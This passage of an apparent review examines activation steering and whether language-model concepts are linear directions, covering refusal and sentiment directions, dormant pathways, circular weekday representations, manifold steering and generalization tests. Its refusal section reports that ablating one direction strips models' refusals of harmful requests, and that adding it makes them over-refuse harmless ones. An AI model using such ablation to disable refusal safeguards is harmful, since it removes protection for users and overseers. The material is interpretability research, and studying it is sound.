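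The causal evidence is stronger for sentiment. Tigges and colleagues used gradient descent to find a single sentiment direction, then tested it by patching, which means running the model on two inputs and copying part or all of an activation from one run into the other. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) report in *Whose Effect Is It?* that copying only the component along the sentiment direction had 109.8 per cent of the effect of copying the whole activation.

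A part can have a larger effect than the whole if the remainder has the opposite effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the sentiment direction accounts for 109.8 per cent, the rest must account for roughly −9.8 per cent. A figure above 100 per cent therefore does not show that the direction isolates sentiment more cleanly. Gradient descent tends to find directions that exceed 100 per cent when the loss keeps falling as the effect grows. The sentiment result is good evidence that the direction affects the output, but the extra 9.8 points do not strengthen that evidence.

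Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model's activations, they found a direction that largely controlled whether the model refused requests. Removing the direction made the models much less likely to refuse harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying it could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

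The removal result matters most because the loss of refusals suggests that the models were already relying on the direction. Many different edits might make a model refuse, so inducing refusals alone would be modest evidence. Yao and colleagues add the small qualification that the vector's length matters in the addition test but not in the removal test, so the two results do not concern quite the same mathematical object.

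"A single direction" can mean that one direction is enough or that there is only one. Later work supports the first reading and counts against the second. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including those made for safety and those made because the request was unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each category had its own direction, yet steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. To explain this, the paper proposes that the categories share a core of SAE features, while other features shape the style of each refusal.

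*Minionese* (2026) summarizes two further findings. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions, each containing infinitely many directions that can control refusal. Another group found separate directions for representing a request as harmful and for refusing it, so a model can still represent a request as harmful when refusal is suppressed.

In *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) questioned whether a zero projection on the refusal direction means no refusal. A linear function of an activation is zero at the origin, while an affine function adds a constant, so its zero can be elsewhere. Suppose the projection on some concept's direction averages 6 in texts without the concept and 9 in texts with it. Ablation sets the projection to 0, which is twice as far from 6 as 9 is, and the model may never have processed such activations. In an affine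 account, the baseline for the concept is 6 instead of 0.

Marshall and colleagues tested this on ten models and found that taking the zero point into account gave more consistent control than simple addition. The difference was clearest in an RWKV model, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Ablation made it produce nonsense, while the affine version left its text coherent. The refusal finding still holds with this correction, but it is weaker because the direction is informative only together with a reference point.

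### Different vectors with the same effect

Suppose a model's output depends on only the first two of the three numbers in an activation. The steering vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) then have the same effect on every prompt. The cosine between them is 1/√26, or about 0.20, so a researcher who compared the vectors would think they had little in common. No test of the model's output could show which one is the direction for the concept, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability.

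Real models rarely ignore a coordinate so neatly, but the later layers may ignore some combination of coordinates. For a small push, the change in the model's word scores is approximately αJv, where α is the coefficient, v is the steering vector and J is the Jacobian, the table of sensitivities from this layer to the scores. If J gives zero for some other vector n, then

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

so v and v + n have the same effect. The vectors that J sends to zero form its null space. The dimension of this space is the number of entries in an activation minus the rank of J, which is the number of independent directions that J responds to. In the example, the rank is 2, which leaves a null space of dimension 1.

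Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this argument to prove that every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents pointing in other directions. The proof holds only within the small-push approximation, and only if J has a null space, which is not guaranteed. A vocabulary has far more words than an activation has numbers, so every direction could change the scores at least slightly. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have one on another. For real models, the safer conclusion is that different vectors can have nearly the same effect on a given set of prompts.

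Their experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with difference-in-means vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They added a random perpendicular vector to each steering vector and scored the text with classifiers. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

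The result is weaker than it sounds, because the added vectors had length 1. If a steering vector has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by less than 6 degrees. A separate test used perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vectors and directly measured the change in the model's word scores, which would be zero for a vector in the null space. The perpendicular vectors changed the scores 85 to 105 per cent as much as steering did on Qwen, and 54 to 84 per cent as much on Llama.

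Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that these shifts were 27 to 53 per cent smaller than the gap between steering with the original vector and steering with a random one. Geometry accounts for much of this difference, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart. Even a model equally sensitive to every direction would therefore show a reduction of about 29 per cent. Qwen's reductions were 27 to 33 per cent, about what one would expect with no null space. Llama's were larger, at 32 to 53 per cent, which suggests that some directions matter less than others in that model.

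They also compared the difference-in-means vectors with the first principal component of the same activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the classifier scores for the steered texts barely differed. This would be the best evidence in the paper if both vectors clearly had strong effects. But Cohen's d here compares steered texts with each other, so it is also small when neither vector does much. When they repeated the test with added perpendicular vectors on several sets of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, even on prompts like those used to make the steering vectors. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noise usually increases the spread of the scores, which lowers d.

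To estimate how much of the space is irrelevant, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured activations across 200 prompts and found noticeable variation along at most 63 directions in Llama and 139 in Qwen. But 200 prompts can show variation in at most 199 directions, and steering along a direction may have a large effect even if activations rarely vary along it. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions with little variation match the null space in their proof.

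The general point does not depend on these experiments. Braun made vectors for 36 behaviors from seven types of prompt, and found that the types gave clearly different directions but similar overall performance. One could reply by preferring the shortest vector that works, which would pick (1, 0, 0) over (1, 0, 5). The rule is sensible, but a vector's length depends on the choice of inner product, which training does not determine.

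### Eight hundred perpendicular vectors that write code

An experiment with the chat model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat found more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that each made the model write code. It started with a vector of length 7 that made the model answer questions in Python when added at layer 8. The researchers then used gradient descent to search for other vectors at layer 8 that would produce the same activations at layer 16, requiring each one to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The vectors that worked mostly produced Python, but sometimes other languages. Together they span well over a third of the 2,048 dimensions of the model's activations.

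One explanation is that there is still a single direction for code, and each vector contains a little of it. For perpendicular vectors, the squared cosines with any fixed direction add up to at most 1. If 800 vectors have equal cosines with the code direction, each cosine is at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. The new vectors had a length of around 20, so each could push the activations up to 0.7 along the code direction. The original vector, with a length of 7, would need a cosine of only 0.1 to push them as far.

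The numbers are possible under this explanation, but it wrongly predicts that an average of the vectors should work at least as well as a single vector. If every vector contains a push of 0.7 along the same direction, their average does too, while the unrelated parts shrink. Yet the average of the first 20 vectors produced no code, and averages worked only after rescaling to about the length of a single vector.

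A better explanation may be that the layers in between are nonlinear and can turn very different inputs into similar outputs. The search was designed to find such inputs. In a follow-up check, the code vectors were perpendicular at layer 8 but led to very similar activations at layer 16, while random vectors did not. The model might also store common concepts in several places, though 800 copies seems like too many.

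The original vector worked at a length of 7, but the other vectors tested no longer made the model write code when scaled down to that length. The others may therefore work only by pushing activations far outside their normal range. Even so, a successful edit cannot show that a direction is the only one for a concept, and two perpendicular vectors may represent the same concept.

### An edit that works through an unused pathway

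A vector can also steer a model along a direction that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the problem with a network that simply returns its input. For an input x, the hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × first number + 2 × second number + 1 × third number = x

Only the third number carries the signal from input to output. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it weren't always zero.

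Running the network on 1 and on 5 gives the activations (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the first number from the second run into the first gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. Copying the second number changes nothing. But copying the component along the diagonal between the first two numbers gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This edit works even though the unedited network doesn't use this diagonal to compute its output. The first number differs between the two runs, and copying along the diagonal turns part of that difference into a change in the dormant second number.

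Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. When given a sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John then hands some milk to someone, the model correctly fills in "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass the position of the repeated name to heads in later layers. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. The researchers used gradient descent to find one direction inside this MLP and another in the residual stream that would each make the model switch names when patched. The table shows how far each edit reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100 per cent the preference disappears, and above that the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

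| What they copied | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% |
| Only the part that cannot | 0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% |

Copying the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model, but copying one direction within it removed almost half of the model's preference. As in the small network, removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output eliminated most of that effect. The MLP compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation have no effect on its output.

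Steering by addition is even more prone to this problem. Patching can activate the dormant number only through a difference between two runs, but adding a steering vector can change it directly. In the small network, adding (0, 2, 0) to the activation for an input of 1 raises the output to 5.

Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Wu and others dispute the idea of a dormant pathway in this case. Makelov and colleagues point out that the labels in the small network depend on the coordinates, because after a suitable rotation the diagonal becomes the direction that carries the signal. They argue that a real model is different, because the rotation would have to mix the contents of separate components. It is also possible that the MLP contains two signals that normally cancel out, and that the edit moves only one of them. They think this is unlikely, because it would have to happen in nearly every MLP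 between two communicating components.

The most important reply for steering is that the residual stream, where most steering vectors act, seems safer. The learned direction there kept most of its effect (127.5 per cent) after a similar split, and experiments on the later attention heads supported its role. But Tanyel and Ayvaz found learned directions in the residual stream that changed the output even at places where copying the whole activation had no significant effect, mostly by changing how strongly later tokens attended to those places.

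### Tests that would support a stronger conclusion

The simplest extra test is to measure the unedited model's activations along the steering direction on ordinary text. If the model uses the direction for a concept, the projection should rise and fall with that concept. The second number in the small network fails this test because it never changes. The measurement also shows how far a given coefficient pushes activations beyond their usual range. It cannot rule out that the direction merely correlates with the concept, so Zou and colleagues also call for removing the direction and then restoring it.

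The effect of copying the whole activation is a useful upper reference for the effect of a direction found by gradient descent. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend copying because it involves no training and so shows what the model itself produces at that point. On movie reviews, a direction learned just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B had three times the effect of copying the whole activation. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the loss, training the direction to match the whole activation's effect instead of producing the largest possible one. They found the same pattern across fourteen models. A direction that has an effect where copying the whole activation has none is especially suspect.

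Researchers can also trace an edit's effects inside the model. Makelov and colleagues trusted their residual-stream direction partly because it changed where specific attention heads attended, as earlier work on those heads predicted. An edit that produced the right words through the wrong heads would fail this test. But few behaviors have been explained in enough detail for researchers to use it.

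A researcher who claims that a vector represents one particular concept has to show that steering with it leaves related concepts unchanged. Park and colleagues include this requirement in their definition, and their test on "King" and "king" is a small example. The requirement is much harder to meet for traits such as honesty, because nobody has a complete list of the concepts that should be able to vary independently of honesty.

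To test whether a concept is encoded in a single direction, researchers need to look for vectors of similar length that point elsewhere, have the same effect on new prompts and match how activations vary on ordinary text. Finding none makes the single-direction claim more credible, but if there are several, a plane or a cone describes the encoding better, as later work on refusal suggests.

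## Where straight-line edits fail

The days of the week are the best-known example of a concept that takes two dimensions to represent. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE features that point in similar directions and plotted the part of each activation that a group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the seven days appeared in order around a circle in one plot, and the months did the same in another.

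Two unrelated concepts plotted against each other also fill a plane, so Engels and colleagues set a stricter standard. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as breeds of dog. A circle meets this standard because fixing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

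Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use their circles to calculate. Mistral solved 31 of 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is", and Llama solved 29. Engels and colleagues moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. When they moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended on the point's angle. GPT-2 has the circles too but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

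### Lines and arcs

Suppose the seven days lie on a circle of radius 1, about 51.4 degrees apart, with Monday at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.05, 0.22), about 0.22 from the center. The nearest days to that midpoint, Tuesday and Wednesday, are both 0.81 away, almost as far as neighboring days are from each other (0.87). The arc from Monday to Thursday, by contrast, passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

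A fixed steering vector also doesn't carry over from one day to another. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is well outside the circle and at an angle between Wednesday and Thursday. The edit that moves Monday forward one day therefore moves Thursday slightly backward. Rotating the activation by 51.4 degrees within the plane would move any day forward by one.

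A linear probe can still read the day. A probe for Wednesday computes the dot product of the activation with Wednesday's own point on the circle. The result is 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and less for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Wednesday. Seven such probes, one per day, can identify any day. But no single direction can represent the week in order. Tuesday and Sunday have the same projection along Monday's direction, and directions that separate all seven days put them out of calendar order. The circle is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every concept has one dimension, but it is consistent with the claim that linear probes can read concepts. Engels and colleagues call these features linear because they lie in a flat, low-dimensional part of activation space, and nonlinear only because that part has more than one dimension.

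### Steering along a curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, replaced the straight line with a curve (a manifold is a curve or curved surface, of any dimension). They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded activations at layer 28 of 32. Their method has three steps:

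1. Reduce the activations to 64 dimensions with PCA and average those that share a correct answer. This gives one point for each day.
2. Fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces, through the points in order. Each place on the curve then has a coordinate u.
3. To steer from one day to another, move u steadily from the first day's value to the second's. At each step, replace the model's activation with the point on the curve at u.

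Linear steering moves between the same two endpoints along the straight line (1 − t)h₀ + th₁, with t rising from 0 to 1.

Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbors, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight lines, unrelated words became more likely than any of the days.

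To measure this, they fitted a second curve through the model's unsteered output probabilities and added up how far the steered outputs strayed from it. They called this total "energy", and lower energy means more natural outputs. They also measured the correlation between the distance separating two values in activation space and the distance between the corresponding outputs, where 1 would be a perfect match.

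| Task | Energy, straight line | Energy, curve | Distance match, straight line | Distance match, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.36 | 0.999 |

On average, the curve's energy was 2.8 times lower. Part of this advantage is built in, because the curve passes through the average activation for each intermediate value, where the model naturally gives ordinary outputs. In a more informative test, the researchers worked in the other direction, starting from the natural sequence of outputs and using gradient descent to find activations that would produce it. These paths followed the fitted curve more closely than straight lines did. For weekdays, months and letters, the fit (R²) was 0.75 to 0.78 for the curve, against 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. For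 ages, it was only 0.47, against 0.24.

The method also works in two dimensions. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid, had a model read a random walk across it, and fitted a curved sheet to the model's activations. Moving along one of the sheet's coordinates changed the vertical position of the model's predictions and left the horizontal position almost unchanged. Straight-line edits again made the predictions jump.

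However, straight and curved paths end at the same point, so either works if the only goal is to make the model answer "Thursday" instead of "Monday." The curved path helps when the intermediate values matter.

### Between the days

A spline has points between Monday and Tuesday whether or not the model uses them. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether it does. They fitted the curve with Wurgaft's procedure, but steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 2 as well as at layer 28. At layer 28 the output changed smoothly. At layer 2 it changed in steps, hardly moving near each day and switching quickly in between. The smooth transitions in the manifold-steering experiment may therefore come from editing so close to the output, where few layers remain to process a small change in the activation.

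Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly a small push at layer 2 changed the activation at layer 28. Earlier work had found that models tend to be less sensitive to small pushes near the activations they normally produce. Gupta and colleagues found that sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and that these regions of low sensitivity extended inward and outward from the circle like spokes.

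Time of day is an obvious candidate for what the gaps between days might encode. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but clock times moved activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of a similar size. When Gupta and colleagues gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and steered the day halfway towards its neighbor, the predicted hour moved by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same length along a direction outside the circle's plane moved it by one to two hours.

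When a sentence was uncertain between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near one day's spoke and moved towards the center as the odds became more even, so these sentences didn't fill the gaps either. In 16-token extracts from web pages, the surrounding text mostly shifted the activations for all seven days together, and they fell into seven clusters once the researchers subtracted that shift.

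These results favor the view that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to sit in a circle. The sensitivity evidence is the weakest, because the scores of the weekday names themselves account for some of the pattern, and low sensitivity may not always indicate normal activations. We would also expect separate states for weekdays, since there is no day between Monday and Tuesday.

Other concepts do have intermediate values. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, 2026) studied the image generator FLUX.1, using sequences such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. The researchers generated the five images in each sequence from the same initial noise, so that little else would vary. The activations for the middle stages lay off the straight line between those for the first and last. When the researchers steered along that line,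 the image kept the first style for a while and then jumped to the last.

Their alternative, KANSteer, learns a curve γ and a function that gives each activation a coordinate z on it. To move by α along the curve, it adds

γ(z + α) − γ(z)

If γ is a straight line, this is the same vector everywhere, as in ordinary steering. If γ is the weekday circle, the vector at Monday differs from the one at Thursday, as the worked example required. With the same training data as a linear direction, KANSteer raised a score for how well image changes matched description changes from 0.108 to 0.170. It also lowered FID, a measure of how far generated images differ from a reference set, from 47.9 to 28.6. The curve was useful here because the model can produce the intermediate stages on request, so the researchers could fit the curve to real activations instead of guessing what lay between two endpoints.

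### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

Curves explain why a vector can work at one value of a concept and fail at another. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for uneven results that does not require curved concepts. It keeps the idea that each concept has a fixed direction but drops the assumption that independent concepts can be perpendicular. A space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, so if a model has more concepts than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap.

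Their account starts with a single prompt. Let r be the model's unsteered state, and let r_c be the state that would give a fluent answer expressing the target concept. The line from r to r_c, called the axis, is the ideal steering direction for that prompt. The difference r_c − r is a sum of contributions from many concepts, each with a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts must cancel because the sum of the contributions lies along the axis.

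In practice, a steering vector is an average over many prompts, so it usually deviates from the axis of any particular prompt. The hypothesis is that the direction of this deviation matters. Gao and colleagues summarize the possible deviations in a plane perpendicular to the axis. A deviation towards the target concept's own contribution helps the concept appear, while one towards the other concepts delays or suppresses it. They call the favorable parts of the plane sensitive sectors. The axis and the plane together define the cylinder.

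Suppose the axis is (1, 0), the sum of (0.5, 1) from the target concept and (0.5, −1) from all the other concepts together. The steering vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) both have a cosine of 0.8 with this axis, so on a single-direction account they should work equally well. The cylindrical account predicts that the first will work better, because its off-axis component points the same way as the target's. On another prompt, the target might contribute (0.5, −1) and the others (0.5, 1). The axis would be the same, but the second vector would now work better.

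This is also why Gao and colleagues argue that some failures are unpredictable. A researcher can calculate the size of the miss from the axis, but not which side is favorable, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same axis. Collecting more contrast pairs would not solve this, since even a perfectly estimated average is still one vector for many prompts.

They report consistent evidence of the cylindrical pattern across 100 concepts and several models and steering methods. But the theory describes an idealized space in which every point corresponds to a particular output, and it reduces hundreds or thousands of possible directions of error to two. The argument from limited dimensions shows that some overlap must exist, but not that the overlap is large enough to explain failed steering. Nonlinear responses in later layers could also make the same vector work on one prompt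 and fail on another.

### One direction, four tasks

Hewitt's two experiments, from November 2026, are a more direct challenge because they concern ordinary steering vectors in common language models. He wanted counterexamples closer to everyday steering than the known ones. The weekday circle can still be read out linearly, and another well-known case, an onion-like encoding of position, came from small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences.

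In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to train one vector v together with four coefficients. Adding v at each coefficient steers the model towards a different task and none of the others. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment, for instance about a weekly visit to the corner shop. Hewitt's vector shows that one direction can have several effects, whereas the experiment with 800 perpendicular code vectors showed that many directions can have the same effect.

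In the second experiment, he trained two vectors, v₁ and v₂, each of which steers the model well toward its own task. Their sum, v₁ + v₂, steers the model toward a third task unrelated to either.

| Claim | What it predicts | What Hewitt found |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity as scaling | A longer push along a direction gives more of the same concept | Four lengths of one vector gave four different tasks |
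| Composition as addition | Adding two vectors gives both concepts | The sum of two vectors gave an unrelated third task |

The names of the two claims come from a note that Chris Olah of Anthropic wrote in July 2024 to clarify what the linear representation hypothesis means.

Hewitt concludes that the models process these directions in a highly nonlinear way. The text can also switch for a simpler reason. Even if every word's score changes in proportion to the coefficient, a different word can take the lead. Suppose three words start with scores of 5, 3 and 0, and each unit of a vector adds 0, 3 and 5. The first word leads without steering. At a coefficient of 1 the scores are 5, 6 and 5, so the second word leads, and at 2 they are 5, 9 and 10, so the third does. Adding two vectors together can also put a new word in the lead. If one vector adds 3 to word A and 2 to word C, and another adds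 3 to word B and 2 to word C, the first raises A most and the second raises B most, but together they add 4 to C and only 3 each to A and B.

This effect alone is unlikely to produce four separate tasks, because the scores would have to cross in the right way at many successive words and on many prompts. Nonlinear processing is a more likely explanation. Measuring the word scores at coefficients between the four would show how much each cause contributes. In either case, a researcher who tests a vector at one strength cannot assume that increasing the strength will produce more of the same behavior, or that a second vector will only add its own effect.

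Neither experiment shows that every direction behaves like this, and Hewitt says that some directions may be truly linear. He objects to relying on linearity as a general rule, especially for safety, because it may hold only for some directions and in some contexts. He advises researchers to expect that a model may process any edit in a complicated way, and to focus on strong evaluations.

### Are optimized vectors natural?

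The obvious objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial. Gradient descent searched for a direction with these odd properties, and a search through thousands of dimensions can find directions that the model never uses. A defender of the hypothesis could say that it always applied only to directions that correspond to real features, such as difference-in-means vectors or SAE features.

Hewitt rejects the distinction because he sees no reason to call difference-in-means or SAE vectors more natural. He points out that an average of activations in a high-dimensional space is an odd object too, and that optimized vectors perform better. He argues that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition is defensible and excludes his counterexamples. He accepts that such a definition may exist.

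His point about performance is the weakest part of this reply. Makelov and colleagues showed that an edit can work through a normally dormant pathway, so successful steering is poor evidence that a vector matches something the model uses. The request for a definition is fair, but it is harder to meet than it looks.

A useful definition of a natural direction has to be one that researchers can check before they steer. It can't depend on how they found the vector, because excluding optimized vectors would also exclude some of the evidence for the hypothesis, such as the sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues found. It also can't count a direction as natural because it scales and adds properly, since that would make the hypothesis true by definition.

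The most promising test of whether a direction or an edit is natural uses the model's ordinary activations. A direction would pass if projections onto it rise and fall with the concept in normal text, and an edit would pass if it keeps the projection within the range seen in that text. Hewitt's single direction might well fail at some of its four lengths. Many edits that researchers cite as evidence for linear representations would fail too, including the oversized "Anger" minus "Calm" and Golden Gate edits.

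Manifold steering similarly treats regions where activations are common as natural, and is meant to keep edits within them. This can easily go wrong, as in the weekday results, where the fitted circle passes through all seven days but the model's activations seem to fall rarely on the stretches between them. A definition of "natural" based on normal activations therefore needs data from along the whole path.

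### Adding several vectors at once

People who steer models often want more than one change, such as an answer that is both formal and cheerful. The simplest method is to add the vectors:

v(joint) = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

Cao and colleagues got stronger traits by adding two of their vectors, but combining vectors has not worked reliably. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) had little success merging vectors for several behaviors into one. Adding the separate vectors at different places in the model was more promising. Hewitt cites their work and a 2026 paper by Hong and colleagues as signs that steering for several concepts is hard to make robust, though both papers also propose ways to improve it.

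Adding steering vectors for several traits at once can fail partly because the vectors differ in length. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the lengths of vectors for different traits vary a lot from layer to layer, and that the trait with the longest vector changes with depth. If two perpendicular vectors have lengths 8 and 2, their sum has a cosine of 0.97 with the first and only 0.24 with the second, so the edit mostly adds the first trait. Scaling the vectors to the same length fixes this, but they may still overlap. Four perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a sum of length 2. If each pair has a cosine of 0.5 instead, the sum has a length of about 3.2, and coefficients that were safe when each vector was added alone may together push the activation too far.

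*ORBIT* proposes to rotate the activation for all the traits jointly, which extends Vu and Nguyen's single-trait rotation and stops extra traits from inflating the activation. Rotation addresses the geometry of the edit but not how later layers respond to it. In Hewitt's second experiment, two vectors that worked separately had an entirely different effect when combined, and better scaling would not reveal that in advance. Each combination therefore needs its own test, and ten vectors make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, even if every coefficient is fixed.

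## How far a steering vector generalizes

Researchers usually test a steering vector on questions much like the ones they made it from, but anyone who relies on the vector needs broader tests. It may have to work on new inputs of the same kind, under a differently worded prompt, or in free text if it came from multiple-choice answers. It may have to change what the model does as well as what it says about itself. The method may also have to work on other models, including larger ones. A vector can pass one of these five tests and fail another.

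### New inputs of the same kind

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure how much a vector's effect varies from one question to the next. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-chat on 40 datasets, most of them written by a language model to test an assistant's opinions, personality and attitudes to things like power and shutdown. For each dataset, they used Panickssery and colleagues' method to make a vector from 40 per cent of the questions, then tested it on another 50 per cent.

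Every question has two possible answers. Their measure starts from the model's scores for the two answers:

m = score of the matching answer − score of the opposite answer

They computed m at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line, and called its slope the steerability. If m is −1 at a coefficient of −1, 1 at 0 and 3 at 1, the steerability is 2. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behavior it is supposed to produce.

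Every dataset had some questions with negative slopes, and in several datasets almost half of them did. For a dataset about accepting a new, neutral goal, the slopes clustered around one high value. For others, such as one about preferring immediate rewards, they formed two clusters far apart. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found similar results on 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-chat. At a coefficient of 1, about a third of all questions moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. A vector unrelated to the behavior would move about half the questions each way, so on the worst dataset the steering vector moved questions the right way no more often than chance.

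An average can completely hide how much a steering vector's effect varies between questions. Suppose m starts at −0.5 on each of ten questions. One vector raises m by 1 on every question. A second raises it by 3 on six questions and lowers it by 2 on the other four, which is also an average increase of 1.

| | No vector | Even vector | Uneven vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average m | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
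| Average probability of the matching answer | 38% | 62% | 58% |
| Questions on which the matching answer wins | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Questions moved the wrong way | – | 0 | 4 |

On the four reversed questions, the probability of the matching answer falls from 38 to 8 per cent. Panickssery and colleagues reported average probabilities, which are nearly the same for the two vectors in this example. The share of reversals also has a weakness, because slopes of −0.1 and −3 count equally, and a small negative slope may never change the model's answer.

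Part of the variation comes from the answer format. Although Tan and colleagues balanced the letters, and also "Yes" and "No", when they made the vectors, the model can still respond more strongly to a vector when the matching answer has a particular letter. The favored letter was B for the dataset about neutral goals and A for one about self-awareness. These biases explained much of the variation on some datasets but left most of it unexplained on others. A badly chosen layer does not seem to be the reason. When Tan and colleagues repeated the search for the best layer on the datasets where steering worked worst, they got the same layer for almost all of them.

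### New prompt wording

Tan and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behavior, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans". They put it in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In some tests they made the vector with prompts that encouraged the behavior, then applied it to prompts that discouraged it.

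Steering mostly worked well under the changed prompts for the datasets where it had worked well under the original one, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Rank correlation compares the order of the datasets but not the size of the effects, which were weaker on average under the changed prompts. Vectors also transferred somewhat better between two prompts when the unsteered model answered similarly under both. This is a drawback because people often want to use steering where the model would not behave the desired way by itself.

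Function vectors are more robust to rewording. A function vector is a steering vector made from worked examples of a task. The researcher shows the model prompts with examples such as "hot, cold; tall, short", computes a vector from its activations, and adds that vector to a prompt without examples to make the model do the task.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) made function vectors by subtracting the mean activation on prompts with wrong examples from the mean on prompts with correct examples. He wrote eight phrasings for each of 12 tasks, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =", and tested each phrasing's vector on the other seven. Across six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, this gave 4,032 combinations. The table shows accuracy for some of the tasks on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

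| Task | Same phrasing | Other phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | 0.845 | 0.887 |
| Past tense | 0.892 | 0.793 |
| English to Spanish | 0.833 | 0.656 |
| Antonym | 0.738 | 0.744 |
| Capital of a country | 0.665 | 0.632 |
| Synonym | 0.357 | 0.316 |

Translation lost the most accuracy on other phrasings, mainly because a few phrasings had produced weak vectors. Across the six models, a vector's accuracy on its own phrasing correlated at 0.80 to 0.93 with its accuracy on the others. By comparison, the cosine between two phrasings' vectors was almost no help in predicting transfer. After Nadaf controlled for task, it explained at most another 1.1 per cent of the variation.

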